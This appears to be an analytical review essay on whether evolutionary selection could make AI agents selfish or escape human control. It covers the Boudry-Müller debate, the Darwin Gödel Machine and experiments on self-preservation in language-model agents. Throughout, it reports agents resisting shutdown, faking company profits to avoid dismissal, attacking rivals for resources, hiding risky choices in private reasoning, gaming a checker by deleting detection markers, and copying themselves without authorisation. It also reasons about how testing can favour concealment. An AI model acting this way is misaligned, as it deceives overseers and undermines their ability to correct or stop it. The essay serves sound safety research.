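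A small calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose selfish agents leave $1+s$ copies for every copy that docile ones leave, and developers catch a fraction $d$ of the selfish agents before anyone copies them. Selfishness then declines if

$$(1+s)(1-d) < 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

If selfish agents leave 20% more copies than other agents, developers have to catch more than a sixth of them to stop them from spreading, and more than half if they leave twice as many. Hendrycks expects competition to raise the selfish agents' advantage $s$ and lower the share caught $d$, while Boudry and Friederich expect customers, regulators and developers to keep $d$ high enough. Lewontin's conditions hold under both predictions.

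Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power as examples of competition improving safety. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its inner workings are obscure. Aviation also differs from AI because passengers choose their airline and share the risk of a crash. If an AI agent mainly harms people who didn't choose it, its customers have less reason to select against the harm.

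### Breeders, ecosystems and selection for escape

In April 2026 the dispute moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) with a paper by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, the AI researcher Luc Steels, and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist known for his work on major evolutionary transitions. *Evolvable AI* defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve by Darwinian means.

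Selection can occur in a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, or in an ecosystem scenario, in which it arises in an open environment without human control. Tierra is a small, safely confined example of the ecosystem scenario.

Their main warning is that imperfect control selects for AI that can escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, says that control over the reproduction of AI must therefore be absolute and complete.

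The earlier calculation shows how selection for escape could work even under breeding. Suppose selfish agents have a 20% advantage over docile ones, and developers catch 90% of openly selfish agents but only 10% of those that behave selfishly only outside tests. For each copy that docile agents leave, openly selfish agents leave 0.12 and concealed ones leave 1.08, so concealed selfishness slowly spreads. Without testing, the two selfish kinds would do equally well, so testing gives concealment a ninefold advantage over open selfishness. If developers learn to catch 30% of the concealed agents, those agents leave only 0.84 copies for each docile copy, and concealed selfishness declines.

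Boudry and Friederich object to such stories, arguing that an AI that deliberately hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers responding. The first objection holds for deliberate deception, but selection can produce concealment without intent, as it did with the Avida programs that stopped copying themselves during a test. However, those programs could already copy themselves, which breeders would try to prevent.

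Imperfect control can keep selfishness rare in a bred population, but it may not stop agents that copy themselves without permission, because a few survivors can replace all those that people have deleted. If each such agent makes three copies and defenders delete 70% of them before they can copy themselves, each agent leaves 0.9 successors on average and the population dies out. A variant that loses only 60% of its copies leaves 1.2 and spreads, so a campaign that eradicates the original agents can still fail because of one resistant variant.

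Müller and colleagues also think that animal breeding is a poor guide because people have bred animals for milk or fur colour, which don't help an animal escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may well help it escape. Agents also don't have to be more intelligent than people to be dangerous, since even the rabies virus manipulates mammals. The institute's summary adds that an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive, because people and AI systems need many of the same resources.

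### The exchange with Boudry

Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and in a closely related essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He then argued in a condensed version, published as a letter in PNAS in July, that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their assessment in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry answered them in *What Does AI Want?*.

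Boudry points out that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without the programs becoming harder to control. The example shows that greater ability at a task doesn't bring a desire to escape. But skill at chess gives a program no means of escape, whereas skill at finding weaknesses in computer systems might.

The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues say that so many users, hobbyists and competitors shape the fitness of these models that the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of independent farmers bred the crops of the Middle Ages, and that this was still breeding. He also thinks that AI systems are less likely to all evolve in the same direction if their breeders have different tastes, as the variety of dog breeds suggests.

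Boudry is right that selection by many breeders is still artificial selection. But some breeders may want software that evades filters or is addictive. He accepts that this could do serious social harm, but attributes the harm to the breeders' intentions, as with tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive.

Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that breeding can go wrong because developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Boudry answers that dog breeders also selected by behaviour and appearance, for thousands of years, without understanding genetics.

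The scale of deployment makes this answer less reassuring. A model that fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If people then use it for a million tasks a day, it will fail dangerously about 100 times a day, while a dog with an equally rare fault could bite only the people near it.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry holds that a language model only appears to deceive, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. By contrast, when a moth's wing pattern fools birds, the genes for the pattern spread.

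Boudry's test is useful, but language models may sometimes pass it. Hendrycks notes that a product can win customers by merely appearing useful, and that training on human approval can reward models for telling people what they want to hear. If developers keep the versions that users rate most highly, successful flattery affects which versions have successors, and selection would favour a kind of deception even though humans are doing the breeding. Boudry himself describes market pressure as producing AI that is obedient to the point of sycophancy.

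Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle tends to ignore the benefits of new technologies, and blames it for avoidable deaths caused by delays to nuclear power and vaccines. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. If some escape anyway, he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping to hunt them down.

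### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues say that some current techniques are becoming more like an ecosystem, and their most innovative example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a practical version that replaces proof with testing.

The system keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of program code that directs a language model. In every round, it picks parents from the archive. Each parent proposes a change to its own code, producing a new agent that the system tests on programming problems. If the new agent still works, the system adds it to the archive. Otherwise, the system discards it. Because of the archive, a mediocre agent can become the ancestor of a good one many rounds later.

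The abstract of *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the share of solved problems rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, SWE-bench requires agents to fix real problems from software projects. The agents' improvements included better tools for editing code and a way to review their own proposals.

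Boudry considers this ordinary breeding, because people chose the programming tests and success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. The system's design supports this view, since the agents can rewrite their own code but not the procedure that maintains the archive and picks the parents. Its developers leave letting agents change that procedure for future work. For now, the agents control much of the variation but none of the selection. By Boudry and Friederich's standard, purposeful changes to code make the process less Darwinian than random mutation would.

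Later systems have changed how selection works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 40% of the problems and its descendants average 42%, while another solves 30% and its descendants average 50%. Selection based only on the agents' own scores would favour the first, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second.

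*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports better results than earlier methods with less computing time. An agent optimised with one language model matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on a related test when it ran with a stronger model. People choose the tests that a descendant must pass to count as good, although selecting agents for producing good descendants seems closer to natural selection.

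*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also describes Live-SWE-Agent as evolving "on the fly" because it builds and improves its own tools while it works. These changes happen within a single agent's run, so in the terms used for evolved robots they are closer to plasticity than to selection.

Artificial selection can still produce unwelcome surprises. Lo and Zhao mention an agent that got a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect invented tool use. That agent was a variant from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose developers controlled reproduction throughout, but the score rewarded behavior they didn't want. With a flawed score, a better search only finds such behavior sooner. Control of reproduction lets people withdraw such a variant once they notice it, but doesn't ensure that they will.

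### Evidence on self-replication

An AI system that copied itself without permission would take part of this control from people. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that language-model agents could carry out many of the steps of replication, but didn't yet pose a credible threat of completing the whole process. Müller and colleagues cite later evidence in their July reply. In one study, AI systems replicated without explicit instruction. In another, models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

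Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability didn't arise through evolution, but say it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. According to Boudry and Friederich, the transition would also need a source of variation. A thousand identical copies could do a great deal of damage, but selection couldn't act on them because there would be no differences between them.

### Signs that a population has left the breeder scenario

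Replication alone therefore doesn't show that a population is evolving outside human control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators assess five properties of a system. Regulators would check whether agents can create new instances of themselves, whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist between versions, and whether the system can vary them. They would also examine which pressures favour some variants, and how far the agents can reach into browsers, cloud services, robots or institutions.

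Rana and Singh would also require developers to record the lineage of every variant. Their proposed limits for high-impact systems include banning agents from acquiring cloud computing by themselves or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers would have to sign each variant so that they could revoke it later, and test in advance whether agents in unfamiliar conditions still accept being shut down.

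The five properties measure how easily a system could evolve, not whether people still control it. The Darwin Gödel Machine has new instances, inherited code, variation and benchmark scores that act as selection pressure, so it would meet at least four of the five while still being a case of artificial selection. The proposed limits relate more closely to control, because an agent that deploys itself has taken over part of its own reproduction.

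An investigator could look for more direct signs:

| Test or observation | Under breeding | In an ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the developers' copying procedure | No new copies appear | Copies keep appearing |
| Reverse the selection criterion | The population's traits begin to reverse | The traits change little |
| Trace each copy to a person's decision | Nearly all copies can be traced | Many cannot |
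| Compare which variants leave most copies | Those that do well by the breeders' criteria | Those that copy themselves, find resources or avoid removal best |

No single result would be conclusive. An ordinary computer worm keeps copying itself without its author's help, but it isn't evolving if it has no heritable variation. Evasive variants can also spread under breeding if the breeders' tests miss them, so an increase in evasion alone doesn't show that people have lost control of reproduction. The most convincing evidence would be a population that kept growing without anyone's help and whose inherited differences predicted which agents left more copies.

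The most useful number to estimate would be $R$, the average number of further unauthorised copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it. If $R$ is below 1 and stays constant, a single escape leads to $1/(1-R)$ copies on average, counting the original. That is 2 copies if $R$ is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. If $R$ is above 1, the population can keep growing until it runs short of computers or defenders find a better way to remove the copies. If $R$ rose over generations while the defences stayed the same, that would suggest selection was already at work. Measuring $R$ requires knowing which copy came from which, and unauthorised agents are the least likely to have lineage records.

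## Does self-preservation in language-model agents come from selection?

Some language-model agents already act to keep themselves running. Such an agent is a language model with a prompt and a list of possible actions. The model learned by predicting human text and usually went through further training that rewarded useful answers. Developers choose which models to keep, but not for their ability to escape starvation or shutdown. If these agents protect themselves anyway, selection for survival isn't necessary to produce the behaviour.

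### Attacks and risk-taking in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reproducing used 150, while each energy source gave 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, send messages, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

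The prompt explained these rules but set no goal. With plentiful energy, agents running on GPT-4o-mini still reproduced, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps. To create scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. In another test, they told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north, either by a safe route or across poison that the prompt described as lethal. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or followed the instruction.

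| Model | Attacked under scarcity | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, lethal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

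Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives all these models survival-oriented habits. But a general survival instinct should affect both tests, and the results of the two are not very consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of the trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83% of trials, yet it usually refused to cross the poison.

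Refusing to cross the poison may not be self-preservation either, because setting out doesn't help an agent complete its task if it expects to die on the way. The models that always obeyed advanced about 7 cells north on the lethal route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, so they may often have died before reaching the treasure.

The experiment also seems to have used only six trials per condition, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one when the prompt added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. A gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the sentence made no difference.

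The prompt wasn't neutral, even though it stated no goal. It used the words "die" and "kill", listed each agent's parent and descendants, and gave its age as the number of steps it had survived. It also asked for the agent's thoughts and feelings at every step. A person asked to continue this text would probably write about survival too.

### Threats of dismissal and scarce food

Two studies from March 2026 put agents under more varied pressure. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) made four language models the financial managers of a simulated company. The prompt warned that the agent would be dismissed after consecutive losses and suggested that perhaps nobody was fully monitoring its work. The company made a profit for two years and a loss for the next three. Each model completed five runs, and all 20 runs produced correct reports in the profitable years. Agents then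 reported false profits in 7 runs in the first loss-making year, 10 in the second and 14 in the third. Some also altered the underlying data.

This is serious misbehaviour, but the comparison between years doesn't show that the threat of dismissal caused it, because agents have no loss to hide in a profitable year. Agents might also fake profits to please the board, so the experiment needs runs with the same losses but without the threat.

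Lu and colleagues also wrote a benchmark of 1,000 situations, each with a safe choice that might get the agent shut down and a risky choice that protected it at other people's expense. They told 20 models to give a "superficial thought" for users and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. Lu and colleagues interpret such gaps as concealment.

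The instructions could have produced much of the gap by prompting the model to write two contrasting characters. When three small models gave only one answer, they made the risky choice 4 to 8% of the time, compared with 14 to 46% in their inner thoughts. One larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, reversed the pattern, making the risky choice 25% of the time in its superficial thoughts and 1% in its inner ones. But the multiple-choice format can't fully explain the risky behaviour, which remained about as common when Lu and colleagues removed the listed choices.

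They also looked for a pattern of activity associated with self-preservation inside three models. Strengthening this pattern made risky choices more common, and weakening it made them rarer. Self-preservation therefore seems to correspond to something in the network that affects its choices, but this doesn't show whether it came from text, reward or something else.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, studied how scarcity affects cooperation. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food on a 9 by 9 grid and could move, trade, attack or rest. Each agent lost a fixed amount of food every turn, called upkeep, and died when it ran out.

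| Upkeep per turn | Trades | Turns played | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation is greatest under medium pressure. The total number of trades supports this, but the rate per turn supports it less clearly. At an upkeep of 7, agents traded twice as often per turn as at 2, and their total was low mainly because the game ended early. Most levels had only one run, so the peak at an upkeep of 5 could also be luck.

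In another run, agents could reproduce and survival was easy. They made no attacks in 40 turns, whereas agents with the same upkeep in the main experiment made 76 and 85 in 60 turns. Offspring inherited attributes such as strength and speed, but only three were born, and every agent used the same unchanged model. The difference therefore came from how that model responded to different rules, not from evolution.

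### Four explanations

Masumori and Ikegami favour imitation as the explanation. People write a great deal about hunger, danger and death, so a model that learned from their writing may continue a story about a starving agent as a person would. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and attributes this to the pleading and fear that recur in human texts. If so, natural selection contributed to the behaviour by acting on the writers' ancestors, not on the models.

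If self-preservation comes from imitation, it should already occur before any reward training, be most common in situations that resemble human stories, and appear alongside other human habits. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned this from people's wish to protect others. Self-interest explains such behaviour less easily, unless the agent needs the other models for its task.

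Self-preservation may instead come from instrumental reasoning. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would have a reason to protect themselves, because being switched off would usually prevent them from achieving it. For example, an agent with 100 files to sort has a reason to keep running until it finishes, even if it places no value on its own existence. If this explanation is right, we should expect an agent to stop protecting itself once its task is complete, and to accept destruction if that achieves its goal.

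Lu and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they added a passage about the importance of the mission to their prompts, Qwen3-8B's rate of risky choices rose from 8% to 46%. A passage about the model's value to society raised it only to 15%, and one about long-term benefits only to 18%. The mission passage also had the largest effect on two other models. However, it described a model that had been shut down as a "useless entity", so it appealed to the model's existence as well as its task.

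Rewards in training could produce similar behaviour without the agent reasoning about its goals. Lu and colleagues mention the possibility that if interrupted attempts at a task earn nothing, reinforcement learning may strengthen a habit of working around interruptions. These rewards come from people, whereas those of the simulated foragers evolved.

Reward training of a single model isn't selection among agents. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the training of one model as development, and reserves selection for what happens among whole models that people copy, modify or abandon. If reward training causes self-preservation, the behaviour should become more common as that training proceeds, and the model should also work around other obstacles, such as a locked file. Testing this requires copies of the same model saved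 at different stages of training, because results from finished models alone can't show when the behaviour appeared.

Finally, the prompt may cause the behaviour by leading the model to play a character or by containing conflicting instructions. If so, small changes in wording should have large effects, as the sentence about a game seems to have had on GPT-4o, and clear instructions should make the behaviour disappear.

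These explanations can all be partly true. A model could learn from human text how agents avoid being stopped, become more persistent through reward training, and resist being stopped only when a prompt makes finishing the task seem more important than stopping.

### What happens when the instructions are clearer

The best-known test of unclear instructions concerns shutdown. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working on simple tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the same set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025).

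The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then added to the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, and the model stopped resisting. If it had a desire to survive that overrode instructions, it should have shown at least some resistance with the new prompt.

The result doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning, though. Telling an agent that allowing shutdown matters more than its task changes its goal, so it no longer has a reason to resist. The result also doesn't rule out a weak general tendency towards self-preservation that a clear instruction can overcome. A better test of that tendency would leave the agent with no unfinished work and no instruction about shutdown.

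*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials across 13 models. Models differed greatly in how often they resisted shutdown, and the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown mattered. Surprisingly, they obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules. Unclear wording doesn't obviously explain this difference.

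### Selection among inherited strategies

None of the experiments described so far bred agents for survival. Other researchers have added inheritance and selection to language-model agents, but usually to study traits other than self-preservation.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a game in which one player gives some of its resources to another, who receives twice that amount. Giving makes the group richer, but each player does better in the short run by keeping everything. In each generation, twelve agents played 12 rounds, and the richest six survived. Six new agents then wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

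The agents inherited text. Average payoffs rose over the generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in only three of its five runs. First-generation agents in those three runs gave away an average of 50 to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. The strategies also became more elaborate, which suggests that changes were accumulating. Some of the additions were useless. For example, one strategy from the last generation had a special rule for the final rounds, although the agents never knew how many rounds remained.

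Selection may not have caused the whole increase in generosity, because new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. In the Price equation, this difference belongs to the transmission term. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out such a bias in transmission. They also told the agents that the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could have planned for selection instead of being shaped by it.

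*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) tracks lineages of language-model agents in a simulation, but the prompt for one type of agent sets survival and reproduction as its only goal. If such an agent protects itself, it may be following instructions. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents need energy, have limited lifespans and leave written records that later agents can use and revise. These records form branching lineages consistent with cumulative culture, so what accumulates is partly stored outside the agents and can remain after they die.

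### Selection without instructions to survive

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by keeping the selection rule secret and adding a comparison without selection. Each population had 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for each answer. In one market, a wrong answer incurred a fine of 500. In the other, accuracy didn't matter, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced.

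The researchers removed bankrupt agents. To replace each one, they asked a language model to rewrite the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the neutral populations, they removed two random agents each round and took the prompts from random survivors. Agents had no memory and were told nothing about their balance, the payment rules or bankruptcy.

| Population | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Tokens at start | Tokens at end |
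|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fined for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral populations' rise in accuracy wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it was large enough to suggest that rewriting alone tends to produce more careful prompts. If so, selection accounts for only 27 points of the 57-point rise in the market with fines, and its effect in the market that charged for tokens was larger than the 27-point fall there, because it also had to overcome that tendency. Accuracy in that market ended 57 points below that of the neutral populations.

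Short answers helped agents avoid bankruptcy, so they count as self-preserving behaviour even though the agents did not know they could go bankrupt. Some evolved prompts included instructions to stay silent and not to reason. Masumori and Ikegami's agents, by contrast, talked about survival although no earlier selection had favoured it. Survival language is therefore a poor guide to whether selection has favoured behaviour that helps an agent persist.

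Cumulative evolution was modest. With fines for errors, populations replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, or about 18 over the whole run, which is roughly one replacement for each of the 20 places. Populations in the token market replaced about 50, or two to three per place. Much of the change may have come from selection among early variants rather than from many successive improvements.

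### Selection among models that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), the models themselves took part in copying. Each genome was a short program that, when run, trained a new, very small language model to reproduce the program's text. The environment then sampled text from that model to obtain the next genome, and any sampling errors became mutations. A commercial language model had written the ancestral genome.

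A population of 100 such models competed under a fixed computing budget. Models that used less computing to develop could produce more offspring, but there was no score for accuracy. The share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% after 16 generations, mostly because two mutations spread throughout the population. One made the network larger and the other made it learn faster. The models had about 27,000 parameters and had learned only their own genomes, so they couldn't have imitated human stories about survival.

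Better copying helped the lineage persist, but it didn't prolong any individual's life, because each model lasted only one generation. In an earlier version, Hintze instead chose parents by how little computing they needed to develop. A mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots, but its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

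In another experiment, the genome carried a controller that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Selection acted on the controller's score, which improved cumulatively and was perfect after 107 steps. By contrast, parts of genomes not under selection, such as a story and a list of facts, gradually filled with errors.

Hintze also let models pass on their weights directly, with random mutations. Average accuracy on the block-catching task rose from 50% to at most 60% and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations damaged the code that did the copying. Twelve populations survived by commenting out the line that caused mutations, which let them copy themselves perfectly but left them unable to adapt.

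Larger models are harder to breed in this way. Hintze trained a new model on the output of a parent model with 0.6 billion parameters. The new model copied the genome almost perfectly, but it retained only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Training it took two days on a specialised chip, which is too long to evolve a large population.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

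A test of selection should create several kinds of population from one base model. The agents would do ordinary work while their running time drew down a balance they could see. They could protect the balance by giving up some work to top it up early. As in the market experiment, they would inherit system prompts with small changes and receive no information about the selection rule.

In the survival-selected populations, an agent would keep producing copies of itself for as long as it ran. In the neutral populations, births and deaths would match those in the survival-selected ones but would be assigned to agents at random. In a third kind of population, all agents would run for the same length of time and reproduce only according to the work they completed. This third kind matters because self-preservation might develop as a side effect of selection for something else, as when accuracy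 collapsed in the token market although nobody had selected against it.

The experimenter would then test agents from all populations in unfamiliar settings without selection. For example, an agent that had evolved while sorting invoices might manage a library catalogue and learn that its session was about to close. The experimenter would vary whether the agent's work was finished, how clear the instructions were, and whether the prompt resembled a human survival story.

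| Cause of self-preservation | Survival-selected compared with neutral agents | What else should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for survival | More common, even when work is finished | More generations of selection |
| Imitation of human text | Equally common | A prompt that resembles a survival story |
| Instrumental reasoning | Equally common | Whether work is unfinished |
| Reward in training | Equally common | The amount of reward training before the experiment |
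| Role-play or unclear instructions | Equally common | Plain wording and a clear order of priorities |

The table treats each cause separately, but the results could show a mixture of causes. If neutral agents protected themselves in 20% of tests and survival-selected agents in 50%, selection would account for 30 percentage points, and the other tests would help explain the remaining 20. The comparison should be between populations rather than individual agents, because agents within one population share ancestors and aren't independent evidence.

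After enough generations, an inherited prompt might simply contain an instruction to protect the agent's balance. Selection would explain why the instruction spread, but the agent's behaviour in the new setting would still depend on the base model's ability to follow instructions. A second version of the experiment could keep the prompt fixed and let agents inherit small random changes to the model's weights. The experimenter's program would have to do the copying, so that mutations couldn't damage the copying process as they did in Hintze's populations. If survival-selected agents still protected themselves more than neutral ones, an inherited instruction couldn't be the reason.
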